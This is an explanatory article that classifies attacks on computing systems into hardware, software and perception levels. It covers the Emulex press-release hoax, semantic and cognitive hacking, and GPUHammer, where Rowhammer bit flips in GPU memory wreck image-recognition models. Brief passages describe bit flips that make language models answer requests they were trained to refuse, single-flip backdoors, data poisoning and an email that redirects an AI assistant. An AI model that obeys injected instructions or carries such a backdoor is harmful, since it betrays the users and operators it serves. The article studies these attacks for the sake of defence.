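# Classifying attacks on computing systems and AI: hardware, software and perception-level threats

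## What counts as an attack, and what a classification is for

An attack on a computing system is a deliberate act meant to make the system, or those who rely on it, do or reveal something its owner does not want. Examples include stealing a server for the records on its disks, encrypting a hospital's files and demanding payment, and tricking an accountant by email into paying the wrong firm. Security specialists have sorted attacks into classes since at least the 1980s to count them, warn one another about them and decide what to defend. Artificial intelligence has given them more attacks to classify, because AI systems can go wrong in ways that ordinary software does not.

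A simple classification dating from the 1990s sorts attacks by what the attacker alters. A hardware-level attack alters, damages or reads the physical machine, as when someone smashes a cash dispenser with a hammer. A software-level attack makes programs or protocols (the rules by which computers exchange messages) run in ways their owner did not authorise, as when a virus deletes files. A perception-level attack leaves the system running but misleads it or its users about the world, as when someone blows cigarette smoke into a smoke detector to empty a building.

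### Attacks, threats and vulnerabilities

Official definitions of an attack differ on whether it has to succeed. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidance for the US federal government, lists four definitions of *attack* from its publications in its online glossary. One covers any attempt to gain unauthorised access, while another requires that a threect become real and affect the system. Someone who types three wrong passwords into a colleague's email account has carried out an attack under the first of these definitions but not the second.

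*A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (Howard and Longstaff, 1998) defines an attack as a series of steps intended to achieve an unauthorised result, whether or not they succeed. "Unauthorised" means that the owner or administrator has not approved it. The same keystrokes can therefore be an attack on one system and a routine test on another whose owner has hired someone to try to break in.

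"Threat" is a broader term than "attack" because a threat doesn't need an attacker. NIST defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system. *An Introduction to Information Security*, NIST's 2017 guide for newcomers, lists power failures, floods and data-entry mistakes as well as thieves and spies.

A vulnerability is a weakness in design, code, hardware or procedure that an attack uses. A home router that still has its factory password is an everyday example. Howard and Longstaff distinguish weaknesses of design, which remain even if the engineers build the thing perfectly, from errors in building a sound design and errors in setting up the finished product, where the router belongs. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability* page adds unexpected interactions between systems and changes in the environment, so two products that are safe apart may be unsafe together.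 (CERT/CC is the incident-response centre at Carnegie Mellon University that the US defence research agency DARPA founded after a worm spread across the internet in November 1988.)

In the standard account, security protects three properties of information. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see it, so a nurse who looks up a neighbour's medical record breaches confidentiality. Integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys it, so a student who raises a grade in the school's database violates integrity. Availability means that people can reliably get the information when they need it, which a dentist cannot do if malicious software has locked the appointment book.

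NIST further divides integrity into data integrity, which holds when no one has altered the data without authority, and system integrity, which holds when the system does its job free from manipulation. Neither guarantees that the information is true. In the smoke-detector case, the stored data are untouched and the device works as its maker intended, yet the alarm is false. NIST's definition of integrity does include authenticity, so a message with a forged sender would violate it. The definition is less useful when the channel is genuine but the content is wrong, which is the situation many perception-level attacks are designed to create.

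### Models, weights and agents

In machine learning, a model is a program that uses a large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights automatically by running the model on many examples, measuring how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. For instance, a spam filter trained on enough sorted mail has weights that separate junk from legitimate messages. Inference is the use of the trained model on new inputs, and it normally leaves the weights unchanged. A language model is trained on a large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it writes by repeatedly making that prediction and adding the result to the text so far. An agent is an AI system, now usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools such as email, browsers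 or code.

These parts give an attacker targets that an ordinary program lacks. Someone can tamper with the training examples long before anyone uses the model, change the weights in a file or a machine's memory, or prepare an input that causes the finished model to make an error. When the model drives an agent, a wrong output can lead the agent to make a wrong payment. NIST (2025) therefore classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the stage of the life cycle.

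### Why people classify attacks

A taxonomy is a set of classes with stated rules for deciding which class a thing belongs to. Bishop and Bailey (1996), in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, took biology as their model, where a zoologist who follows the rules will always put two animals of the same species in the same class. They wanted the same consistency for security flaws so that investigators could count the flaws of each kind to see where effort would be useful, and look for new ones under the conditions in which that kind arises.

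Counting depends on shared terms, which the field lacked in the 1990s. Howard and Longstaff complained that organisations gathered a lot of security information but could not combine or compare it, because each used its own terms. Definitions still vary widely. NIST's entry for *vulnerability* lists 18 from federal publications, a few of them near-duplicates, ranging from an error in computer software to "the inability to withstand adversity". Two agencies that each report a hundred vulnerabilities may therefore have counted different kinds of things. Large counts are possible when one person applies one scheme throughout. *Towards a Cyber Conflict Taxonomy* (Applegate and Stavrou, 2013) reports that Howard classified 4,299 internet security incidents in a 1997 study, recording the attackers and their objectives as well as the technical details.

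Howard and Longstaff took six requirements for a good taxonomy from a 1994 book by Edward Amoroso. The classes should be mutually exclusive, so that no attack belongs to more than one, and exhaustive, so that every attack belongs to one. They should also be unambiguous. Classification should be repeatable, so that two analysts with the same report, or one analyst on different days, reach the same answer. The taxonomy should be accepted, which requires categories logical and intuitive enough for people to adopt. It should also be useful, so that classifying attacks with it teaches something about the field.

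Hardly any classification meets all six requirements. Plain lists of attack terms do worst in Howard and Longstaff's review. The terms can overlap: "virus" and "logic bomb" (code that does its damage on a set date or when some condition arises) commonly appear on the same list, although a virus may contain a logic bomb. A short list of results, such as corruption, leakage and denial of service, can classify many individual attacks without ambiguity. But it tells an analyst little, and it has no category for an intruder who only wants access, or who uses computing power without slowing anyone down. Peter Neumann and Donald Parker had drawn up a list of eight types from actual cases. Howard and Longstaff accept that a list of this kind could meet the first four requirements if its makers were careful, but it is hard to remember and doesn't show how the types are related.

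These requirements conflict. Narrow classes give analysts more information than a few broad ones, but they tend to overlap and are harder to apply consistently. Bishop and Bailey found this overlap in three existing vulnerability schemes, using two security flaws to show that each scheme allowed more than one placement. Howard and Longstaff concede that a taxonomy only approximates reality and that even a satisfactory one will fall short somewhere, particularly when the incident reports are vague.

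### The chain from attacker to result

They proposed describing an attack as a sequence instead of classifying it from a single list. An attacker uses a tool to exploit a vulnerability and perform an action on a target, which leads to an unauthorised result. Each part of the sequence has its own short list of values.

| Link | What it records | Some of the values |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Who acts | Hackers, spies, vandals, professional criminals |
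| Tool | The means of exploiting a weakness | Physical attack, user command, script or program, information exchange |
| Vulnerability | The kind of weakness | Design, implementation, configuration |
| Action | The step against the target | Probe, flood, authenticate, bypass, copy, steal, modify |
| Target | What the action is directed at | Account, process, data, component, computer, network |
| Unauthorised result | What follows | Increased access, disclosure, corruption of information, denial of service, theft of resources |
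| Objective | What the attacker wants in the end | Status or thrill, political gain, financial gain, damage |

The links nest into events, attacks and incidents. An action and a target together make an event. Most events are innocent, such as an employee logging in, but an event becomes part of an attack when a tool, a vulnerability and an unauthorised result are added. One or more attacks, together with the attackers and their objectives, make up an incident. An analyst can therefore record a burglary followed by a fraudulent login as two attacks within one incident, whereas a flat list would force a choice between them.

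Howard and Longstaff define some terms more strictly than ordinary speech does. Stealing means leaving the owner without the thing, so duplicating a file is copying, not stealing. Logging in with another person's valid password counts as authenticating, while bypassing means getting in by a route that avoids the login. The tool column needed a special rule because a toolkit contains scripts and a script issues commands, so the analyst records only the most elaborate tool in use. This convention makes the classes exclusive "in practice", in their words, but loses some detail.

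The chain also helps assign defences, since an attacker has to complete every link. Police can investigate suspects, administrators can search their machines for attack tools and repair known weaknesses, and access controls can block the action. Encryption can keep a file's contents secret even after an intruder reaches it.

The column of results is narrower than the other columns. Every result except disclosure is defined as something that happens to a computer, a network or the data on one. "Information exchange" includes social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or breaking a security rule), but as a tool for reaching one of the listed results. The list has no obvious place for a case in which someone believes a false message and acts on it, but no machine or file is disturbed. This is a reason to define an attack, as above, by its effect on the system "or those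 who rely on it".

### Three questions for placing a case

An attack can often be assigned to more than one layer of a system, because the place where the attacker acts, the weakness that makes the act possible and the place where the harm appears can differ. Rae and Wildman (2003) encountered this problem in *A Taxonomy of Attacks on Secure Devices*, which covers smartcards, cash machines and similar equipment. They sorted attacks by the access an attacker needs, from owning the device to only exchanging data with it over a network, and recognised that in the network case no one can tell an attack on hardware from an attack on software.

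Other researchers also classify attacks along more than one dimension. Hansman's *A Taxonomy of Network and Computer Attack Methodologies* uses four: the attack vector (the route in), the target, the vulnerability and the payload. Applegate and Stavrou separated the vector, which may run through people, processes or technology, from the impact on information, operations and systems. They let an event as a whole belong to several classes at once, whereas Howard and Longstaff had tried to keep classes exclusive by dividing incidents into smaller parts. Applegate and Stavrou also cited an earlier study of operational risk, which observed that a risk in one class can trigger a risk in another.

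Three questions are enough to compare very different cases: where the attacker acts (the entry point), which weakness the attacker exploits (the flaw), and where the harm appears (the effect). Each answer can fall at a different level.

Suppose a thief takes an unlocked laptop that its owner has left on a café table. The browser has saved the password to the owner's bank account, and the bank requires nothing else. The thief opens the bank's website, lets the browser fill in the login form and transfers the money.

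In Howard and Longstaff's terms, the incident begins with a physical attack, in which the thief steals a computer. In the second attack, the tool is a user command, the vulnerability is one of configuration (a saved password not protected by a lock), the action is to authenticate, the target is an account and the result is increased access. The transfer is arguably a third attack, since it changes the bank's records without the customer's approval. Leaving a laptop unattended fits NIST's definition of a vulnerability, which includes weak procedures, but doesn't fit any of Howard and Longstaff's three kinds very well.

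By the three questions, the case starts at the hardware level because the entry point is the machine itself. The flaw used is mainly in the software and its settings. The browser fills in the password for whoever is at the keyboard, and the bank accepts it as sufficient proof of identity. The effect appears at the bank, on computers that nobody broke into. One could even call that last step a perception-level attack, because the bank's system runs as designed but misidentifies the person logging in.

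The answers can also vary separately. If the thief had tricked the owner into typing the password on a fake banking page, the entry point would have been the owner's judgement, but the effect would have been the same. If the laptop had had a locked screen and an encrypted disk, it would still have been stolen, but the owner would probably have lost only the price of the laptop. A second check at the bank, such as a code sent to the customer's phone, would have protected the account without making the laptop harder to steal. Separating the answers also helps with counting, because the police will record a theft and the bank will record an account fraud, and anyone who adds their totals will count one incident twice.

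## The forged Emulex press release and the three-level scheme

The forged Emulex press release, a fraud on the US stock market in August 2000, fits poorly into Howard and Longstaff's list of results because it deceived people without disturbing any computer. Two months later, the security writer Bruce Schneier used it in *The Third Wave of Network Attacks* to illustrate a scheme that sorts attacks into physical, syntactic and semantic ones, which correspond to the hardware, software and perception levels. The military analyst Martin Libicki had introduced the scheme in *The Mesh and the Net* (1994), and researchers at Dartmouth College later narrowed its semantic class to attacks on human beings. These writers disagree about who or what a semantic attack has to mislead, and the answer affects where many attacks on AI systems belong in the scheme.

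### A press release that nobody checked

Emulex, a Californian company, made adapters that sped up data traffic on large computer networks. Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old student, had recently left a job at Internet Wire, which distributed companies' press releases to news organisations. On 17 and 18 August, he sold 3,000 Emulex shares short at an average price of $80, according to the US stock-market regulator, the SEC (2000). He borrowed the shares and sold them, hoping to buy them back for less. Instead, the price rose to more than $113 by 24 August, leaving him with a paper loss of over $97,000.

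That evening Jakob emailed Internet Wire under an alias from a computer at his college, claiming to act for Emulex and attaching a press release to publish. It announced that the chief executive had resigned, that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts and that Emulex would revise its earnings from a profit to a loss. *Fake Emulex Release Was Sent Via E-Mail*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the executives were in fact still in their posts and that net income for the quarter had more than tripled, to $9.6 million.

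Internet Wire published the release at 9:30 the next morning, New York time, as the market opened. According to a University of Notre Dame case study from Page (2002), an association of corporate communications executives, the price slipped only from $113 to $103 over about the next forty minutes, and few news services paid attention because the stock was often volatile. At 10:13 Bloomberg News sent much of the release to trading desks around the world. Over the next 16 minutes, according to the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001), investors traded 2.3 million shares and the price fell from $103.94 to $43. Nasdaq halted trading at 10:29, after Emulex told it that the release was false. Trading resumed that afternoon and the shares closed at $105.75.

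Jakob bought shares during the crash to close his short sale, which earned him over $54,000. He then bought 3,500 more and sold them three days later for a profit of over $186,000. The FBI arrested him on 31 August. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 44 months in prison.

Other investors could not undo their trades. A Nasdaq spokesman told CNNfn (2000) that SEC rules did not allow the exchange to cancel trades made before the halt. Schneier wrote, without giving figures, that the people who lost most had preprogrammed sell orders, which investors use to limit losses by selling automatically once the price falls to a set level. Someone with an order set at $90 might have sold at $60 during the plunge and missed the recovery to above $100 by the end of the day. Page reports estimates that shareholders lost nearly $50 million in total.

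The hoax damaged no machines, and every program involved did only what its owner had authorised. The mail system delivered an email, Internet Wire's website displayed text that its staff had approved, and brokers' computers carried out customers' orders. Jakob didn't need a stolen password because he knew how his former employer handled releases.

The forgery exploited weak checking. Internet Wire's chairman blamed a "sophisticated fraud" by someone familiar with the company's procedures, but Page points out that nobody had contacted Emulex to confirm the news. The time difference made checking harder, because the release came out at 6:30 a.m. in California, before Emulex's executives had arrived at work. Bloomberg also took the release at face value, and its reputation made investors more likely to believe the story. Someone who looked for confirmation would have found several respected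 outlets reporting the same news, all relying on one email.

The courts treated the news services as victims. Adweek's *Suit Against Bloomberg and Internet Wire Dismissed* quotes a federal judge who called them "unwilling dupes" and rejected a shareholder's claim for damages.

The same weakness can cause a crash without an attacker. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) examines a day in September 2008 when a six-year-old article about the bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company resurfaced online. Investors mistook it for current news, and the share price fell by as much as 76 per cent within minutes.

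### Libicki's physical, syntactic and semantic levels

Libicki wrote about future conflict over "the Net", his name for the civilian networks that cities and economies would come to depend on. He divided attacks on it into three levels. Physical attacks strike switches, cables and databases. Syntactic attacks disable the network's operating logic and make it crash. Semantic attacks insert false statements into the network as if they were real. Libicki suggested that semantic attacks may in practice be the most dangerous and physical attacks the least, although most observers would rank them the other way round.

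He thought that society could limit physical attacks fairly cheaply, because the important equipment was small, hard to find and easy to duplicate. He also thought people feared syntactic attacks more than they should, because computers in 1994 accepted data from strangers but rarely programs, and a virus usually needed its victim to run an infected program. He expected this protection to weaken as networks began to carry programs along with data.

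Semantic attacks would become serious once software started to draw conclusions and negotiate on people's behalf. In one of Libicki's examples, a bank uses a program as its loan officer. The program detects that many promising applicants want their loans paid into the People's Bank of the Third World, which isn't on the list of registered banks, and it relaxes its rules to win their business. The applications are fabricated, and the People's Bank is a front for illegal arms deals. An attacker could discover how to exploit such a program by sending it a thousand invented cases and looking for patterns in its replies.

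*What Is Information Warfare?* (Libicki, 1995) distinguishes semantic attacks from ordinary hacking by their effect on the system. A hacker makes a system fail, whereas a semantic attack leaves it running, and its users believe it is working properly even though it gives "answers at variance with reality".

In one of his examples, a nuclear power station might shut itself down when its sensors detect signs of an earthquake, so an attacker who fed the sensors false signs could cut off the electricity. Manipulated sensors have since become a practical concern for power grids. In another, a health server might collect case histories from doctors and continually recalculate how well each drug works. Attackers could submit invented histories that made a useless remedy look effective, and doctors who consulted the server would find it running normally and prescribe the remedy. In 1994 Libicki had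 called this "false learning", and it closely resembles what researchers now call data poisoning.

The test is hard to apply to the Emulex hoax. Libicki counted a semantic attack as a failure if users noticed that something was wrong, but he didn't say how long the deception had to last. The hoax lasted an hour, long enough for Jakob to profit. It is also hard to say which system gave the wrong answer. The news services' screens showed a false report, but it was exactly what an editor had put there, and the investors drew the conclusion themselves.

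Libicki did not think the threat was urgent. He discussed it in 1995 under "cyberwarfare", which he considered the most fictitious of his seven forms of information warfare. Few servers of the kind he described existed, and he expected designers to develop safeguards before such servers became common. Sensors of different types in different places would be harder to fool at the same time. Human supervisors would reject data that a computer accepted but that looked false to them.

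He also relied on digital signatures, which are codes that a sender computes from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since.

Libicki himself saw problems with these safeguards. A signature identifies a key, so somebody has to keep a reliable record of who owns each key. In 1994 he imagined a master list that linked signatures to photographs, fingerprints or DNA, but he doubted that Western societies would accept what amounted to a national identity card. In 1995 he conceded that online fraud could move too fast for human oversight. The Emulex case supports that concern because the worst of the damage took 16 minutes.

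### Schneier's third wave

Schneier credited Libicki with the three levels and described them as successive waves of attacks. Physical attacks came first, and engineers responded with spare equipment and protocols that don't depend on any one computer. Syntactic attacks, which exploit flaws in software, cryptography and protocols, had occupied the security profession for decades. Semantic attacks, which he defined as those that target "the way we, as humans, assign meaning to content", were just beginning, and he predicted that they would soon be more serious than either of the other kinds.

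One of Schneier's examples is a hoax recipe by the magicians Penn and Teller. It combines five teaspoons of baking soda with a cup of lemon juice, so the mixture erupts all over the kitchen. They suggested slipping a copy into a friend's kitchen, and he noted that it would be easier to post it on a cookery website and wait for search engines to find it. The recipe would deceive the cook even though the text arrived exactly as its author wrote it.

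Schneier's examples soon go beyond his definition, however, to attacks that need no human reader. He argued that computers are easier to fool than people because they accept a much narrower range of input. A person who reads something surprising can look for another source, but a program cannot seek more evidence and often has no way to determine what would count as evidence. He asked whether false inputs could divert aircraft, mislead industrial control computers or confuse self-driving cars. A shorter version of the essay, *Semantic Network Attacks* in Communications of the ACM, drops the words "as humans" from the definition without comment.

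The preprogrammed sell orders are his only example of software in the Emulex case, and they fit the argument imperfectly. A sell order responds to the share price, and shares really were trading at $60, so the software received correct data even though the forged release had misled the traders. Unlike a sell order, a human holder might have asked why the price was falling.

Schneier disagreed with Libicki about defences. He dismissed digital signatures and authentication as "cryptographic magic wands" and argued that a solution would have to deal with people, not mathematics. The Emulex hoax only weakly supports this argument. If Internet Wire had accepted only releases whose signatures it could match to Emulex or a known agency, Jakob's alias would probably have failed. A telephone call to Emulex would also have exposed the hoax. Schneier's point is stronger when the attacker doesn't impersonate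 anyone, because a signature can prove who wrote a statement but not whether it is true.

The NEI Webworld share fraud of November 1999 is a better example. *Cognitive Hacking* (Cybenko, Giani and Thompson, 2003) describes how two graduate students at the University of California, Los Angeles, and an associate bought almost all the shares of NEI, a bankrupt company, for between 5 and 17 cents each. They then posted more than 500 messages on internet message boards under many names, claiming that a takeover was coming and that the shares would reach $5 to $10. Under other names, they posed as an imaginary wireless company that wanted to buy NEI. The price rose from 13 cents to $15 in less than a day, and half an hour after the peak it was 25 cents. The men made about $364,000 by selling during the rise.

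Signatures on those messages would have confirmed only that each came from the holder of its account. They would have exposed the fraud if each account had been tied to one identified person, but that requires a kind of identity register that Libicki doubted people would tolerate.

### The Dartmouth project and cognitive hacking

George Cybenko, Annarita Giani and Paul Thompson studied NEI Webworld as part of Dartmouth's Semantic Hacking Project, which ran from 2001 to 2003. They called physical and syntactic attacks "autonomous" because these operate entirely within computers and networks. They focused on "cognitive" attacks, which succeed only if human users change their behaviour in response to a manipulated view of reality. They acknowledged that this category is narrower than Libicki's semantic class, and left attacks on software agents for future work.

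Their formal definition of cognitive hacking begins with gaining access to a computer system, which would exclude both NEI Webworld and Emulex, where the attackers did not break into anything. The researchers solve this problem by treating the whole World Wide Web as one system and its users as part of it. The integrity of such a system includes the correctness of the information people get from it. This fills the gap in the standard account of integrity, because a false posting can then violate integrity even when nobody has tampered with a file.

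The broader notion of integrity is difficult to apply because much ordinary persuasion is misleading. The researchers admit that advertising is hard to distinguish from cognitive hacking. They discuss Jonathan Lebed, a 15-year-old who bought shares, praised them online under several names and made $800,000 in six months. The SEC let him keep part of the money, from which the researchers infer that the law on his case was unclear.

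The boundary with social engineering also changed. *Cognitive Hacking and the Value of Information*, a 2002 workshop paper by Cybenko, Giani and Thompson, excluded tricks that obtain a password for use in a later technical attack. Their 2003 chapter nevertheless includes emails that lured PayPal customers into entering their login details on a fake website. It also describes a computer worm disguised as a Microsoft security update. The worm was a syntactic attack, but it spread because people were deceived into opening it.

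The researchers used a betting model to show what a cognitive attacker gains by changing beliefs. Suppose that two horses race repeatedly and a gambler divides all available money between them each time. Horse *i* wins with probability *pᵢ*, the gambler stakes the fraction *bᵢ* on it, and a winning bet pays *oᵢ* times the stake. The long-run growth rate of the gambler's wealth is

*W* = *p₁* log(*b₁o₁*) + *p₂* log(*b₂o₂*).

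The gambler's wealth grows fastest over many races when the share staked on each horse equals its probability of winning, so an attacker who knows what a careful gambler believes can predict the bets. If two horses are equally good and each pays double, staking half the gambler's wealth on each leaves that wealth unchanged. Suppose that a false report, which changes neither the horses nor the odds, persuades the gambler that the first horse wins 90 per cent of the time. The gambler stakes 90 per cent on it and expects wealth to grow by about 44 per cent per race. In fact it shrinks by 40 per cent per race on average, because it is multiplied by 1.8 after half the races and by 0.2 after the rest. For Emulex, the researchers treat a rise and a fall in the share price as the two horses.

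### Seven countermeasures

The project proposed seven ways to detect false information before people act on it. The first three in the table apply when only one source is available, such as a company's personnel database. The others compare several sources.

| Countermeasure | How it works | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Source authentication and trust ratings | Verify who the source is and score its past accuracy | Needs time and wide agreement on the ratings |
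| Trajectory modelling | Compare new information with past data or a forecast | A series of small falsehoods can pass unnoticed |
| Ulam games | Ask questions designed to reveal the truth despite some lies | Needs a dialogue and a known limit on the number of lies |
| Collaborative filtering | Combine users' reports on how reliable each source is | Processes opinions about the information, not the information itself |
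| Byzantine generals models | Let honest participants reach agreement although others lie | Needs repeated exchanges under fixed rules |
| Collusion detection | Look for groups of messages that agree suspiciously well | Coordinated messages may look like ordinary agreement |
| Linguistic analysis | Use writing style to find texts by the same author | Works poorly on short messages |

In a Ulam game, named after the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, a questioner tries to find a number by asking yes-or-no questions of someone who may lie a limited number of times. If every answer is true, twenty questions are enough to find a number between one and a million, because each answer can halve the range. If up to *k* answers may be lies, the questioner can ask everything 2*k* + 1 times and trust the majority, but even a single permitted lie then raises the total from 20 questions to 60. Mathematicians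 have looked for more efficient methods using error-correcting codes, but Cybenko and colleagues doubted that the approach would help with the frauds they had documented, in which nobody could question the source.

*The history of the semantic hacking project and the lessons it teaches* (Thompson and Guillory, 2025) argues that three of the methods might have exposed the NEI Webworld fraud. Trust ratings could have reduced the influence of unknown users, trajectory modelling would have flagged the sudden jump in price, and linguistic analysis could have shown that a few people had written hundreds of messages. This is plausible but optimistic. The price jumps only after some victims have started buying, message-board posts are often short, and someone who controls many accounts can have them recommend one another.

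Source authentication would have been the most useful of the seven countermeasures against the Emulex hoax. Comparing several news services would have been misleading because they were all repeating the same release. None of these judgements is based on a full trial, and the project built a working prototype of only one countermeasure. *Cognitive hacking and intelligence and security informatics* (Thompson, 2004) describes a prototype called News Verifier.

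### What a semantic attack has to mislead

Libicki describes semantic attacks as targeting the system's picture of the world, while the Dartmouth group describes them as targeting the human user. Schneier's wording matches the Dartmouth group's, but his examples include any person or machine that makes decisions. Thompson and Guillory also take this wider view, describing semantic attacks as manipulating decisions "whether by a human, a software agent, or an organization". The choice of definition affects how attacks on AI systems are classified.

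| Attack | System's picture of the world | Human user | Any decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged Emulex release | Doubtful, since people drew the false conclusion | Yes | Yes |
| Altered road sign that a car misreads | Yes | Not if the car drives itself | Yes |
| False measurements in a power grid | Yes | Only if operators act on them | Yes |
| Poisoned training data | Yes, if the model learns something false | Only if its answers then mislead someone | Yes, if the model learns something false |
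| Email that redirects an AI assistant | Doubtful | Not if the assistant acts alone | Doubtful |
| Faked video call | Doubtful, since the video software gives no answers | Yes | Yes |

The human-user definition fits deepfake fraud well but leaves out most attacks on machines that act by themselves. Libicki's definition covers those attacks better but fits deepfake fraud less well. The widest definition covers both groups, so it is the natural choice for perception-level attacks if these can mislead either a system or its users.

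The attack on the redirected assistant is hard to classify under every definition. The attacker's email may contain no false statement about the world, only an instruction that the assistant should not obey. The attack could equally be called semantic, because the assistant is mistaken about who is giving the order, or syntactic, because it runs a stranger's commands without authorisation.

Libicki's test also covers some attacks that begin in the hardware. An attacker who changes a model's weights in memory may leave the model running normally but giving wrong answers. The test depends only on the effect, so it cannot distinguish this attack from one that uses false data.

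The entry point of the Emulex hoax was Internet Wire's staff, whom Jakob reached by ordinary email. The flaw was procedural, because Internet Wire trusted the sender and other news services trusted Internet Wire. The hoax's effect was on investors' decisions and then on their accounts. The entry point, flaw and effect were all at the perception level, although preprogrammed sell orders extended the losses to people who may never have seen the release.

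## Flipped bits in a GPU's memory

Rowhammer is a flaw in memory chips that lets a program change stored data by repeatedly reading other data nearby. Researchers have studied it in ordinary computer memory since 2014. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed that it also affects a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most machine-learning models. By changing a single bit, they cut the accuracy of image-recognition models from as much as 80 per cent to almost nothing. The attack makes the machine itself malfunction, although users see only a model that gives bad answers. In the Emulex hoax, by contrast, every machine worked as intended and people drew a false conclusion.

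### How Rowhammer works

A memory chip stores each bit, a 0 or a 1, as electric charge in a tiny cell. The cells lie in rows, and the chip has to activate a whole row to read any part of it. The charge leaks away, so the chip refreshes every row many times a second. On the A6000, the Nvidia workstation GPU that GPUHammer attacked, a full round of refreshing takes 23 milliseconds.

Activating a row makes charge leak slightly faster from the rows beside it. This is normally harmless because the next refresh restores the charge. But a program that activates one row thousands of times between refreshes can drain a weak cell nearby until its bit changes. In some cells a full charge stands for 0, so bits can flip in either direction. Flipping a bit on the A6000 took at least 12,300 activations. *GDDRHammer* cites thresholds of about 139,000 for DDR3, an older type of computer memory, and 10,000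 for its successor, and attributes the drop to denser chips with smaller cells.

Manufacturers have added a defence that looks for rows that are activated unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows at once, 16 in each section of the A6000's memory, so attackers overload it with decoy rows.

Operating systems keep programs apart by giving each one its own set of addresses, so a program normally cannot refer to another's data. Hu and colleagues point out that these addresses are a software abstraction and do not reflect where the data physically lie. Two customers' data can therefore occupy neighbouring rows of memory. Some cloud services let customers take turns on one GPU, typically for a quarter of a second each, and one customer's data can stay in memory while another's program runs. Model weights are exposed for a long time because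 they normally stay in memory as long as the model is in service.

### What one bit can do to a model

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, a binary form of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, five hold an exponent *e* and ten hold a fraction *f*. For ordinary numbers, the value is

±2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *f*/1024).

A weight of 0.5 is 2^(−1), so *e* is 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the first of those five bits gives 11110, which is 30, and the weight becomes 2^15, or 32,768. This flip adds 16 to *e*, which multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 would become about 655. Most weights in a trained network are between −2 and 2, and any weight in that range has a 0 as its top exponent bit. Flipping the lowest bit of the fraction changes 0.5 only to about 0.5005.

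A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and passes the result to units in the next layer. Suppose a unit has three inputs, all equal to 1, and weights of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, so its total is 0.4. If the first weight becomes 32,768, the total becomes 32,767.9 and the other two inputs hardly matter. This number then dominates the totals of the units that receive it, so by the last layer the model's answer may depend far more on the damaged weight than on the picture. Many image-recognition networks also apply the same weight at every position in the picture, which spreads the damage further.

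Some of these flips do little harm. Many networks replace a unit's negative total with zero, so a weight that becomes hugely negative may only switch off its unit. Lin and colleagues cite *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), an earlier simulation in which almost half of the weights were vulnerable to a single flip of the top exponent bit.

### The GPUHammer experiment

Lin and colleagues tested three Nvidia GPUs with error correction switched off. The A6000, which has 48 gigabytes of memory, and a laptop RTX 3080 both use GDDR6, a common type of graphics memory. The A100, a data-centre GPU, uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers build in stacked layers. The researchers hammered four banks (sections of memory) on each GPU for about 30 hours per bank. They found eight flipped bits on the A6000, with at least one in each bank tested, and none on the other two GPUs.

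The researchers then attacked models on the A6000, with the attacker and victim taking turns on the card. Both used a popular memory manager that immediately reassigns any memory a program gives up, which let the attacker place the victim's weights on a weak cell. The victim ran five models that sort photographs into categories from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. For each model and each of four flips, they made 50 attempts, moving the weights each time so that the flip hit a different one. They reported the worst result.

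| Model | Accuracy before (%) | After a flip in the top exponent bit (%) | After a flip in the fraction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66 | 0.10 | 56.64 |
| VGG16 | 72.22 | 0.08 | 72.20 |
| ResNet50 | 80.26 | 0.08 | 80.24 |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20 | 0.08 | 77.20 |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92 | 0.04 | 69.84 |

Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories would be right 0.1 per cent of the time. Taking the worst of 50 attempts exaggerates what one flip will usually do, but with one of the exponent flips, eight attempts were enough to reduce the five models' accuracy by an average of more than 99 per cent.

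Two of the four flips hit the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight, and the other two hit the fraction. None of the flips hit the corresponding bit of a 32-bit weight, where the same change would turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38. The researchers expected a longer search to find such a flip.

This attack is crude because it breaks the model without controlling which mistakes it makes. Other researchers have chosen their flips more carefully. In *PrisonBreak* (2025), Zachary Coalson and colleagues used at most 25 flips to make language models answer requests they had been trained to refuse. The same year, Xiang Li and colleagues reported that a single flip can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

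### Error correction and Nvidia's advice

The Toronto researchers informed Nvidia in January 2025. The Register's *Nvidia warns its GPUs* (2025) reported that the company issued an advisory on 9 July. Nvidia recommended system-level error-correcting code (ECC). According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, this advice covered workstation and data-centre products from several generations, including the newest, Blackwell. Nvidia also cautioned that the risk varies with the memory chip, platform and settings, The Hacker News (2025) reported.

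ECC stores check bits that the GPU calculates from the data. The A6000 appears to use one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. If one bit flips, the check bits no longer match, and the pattern of the mismatch identifies the bit to restore. If two bits flip within the same 16 bytes, the GPU can detect the error but not repair it. Three flips can produce the same pattern as a single flip elsewhere, in which case the GPU changes a fourth bit and treats the data as repaired.

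All eight flips in the GPUHammer experiment were single-bit flips, so ECC would have corrected them. But ECC takes up a sixteenth of the memory, or 3 of the A6000's 48 gigabytes, and slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent in the researchers' tests. These drawbacks give owners a reason to leave it off. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) found two cloud providers that offered A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC disabled by default. Some newer GPUs, including the H100 and the RTX 5090, have a form of ECC inside the memory chips, which Lin and colleagues thought probably hides single-bit flips.

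### Stronger attacks in 2026

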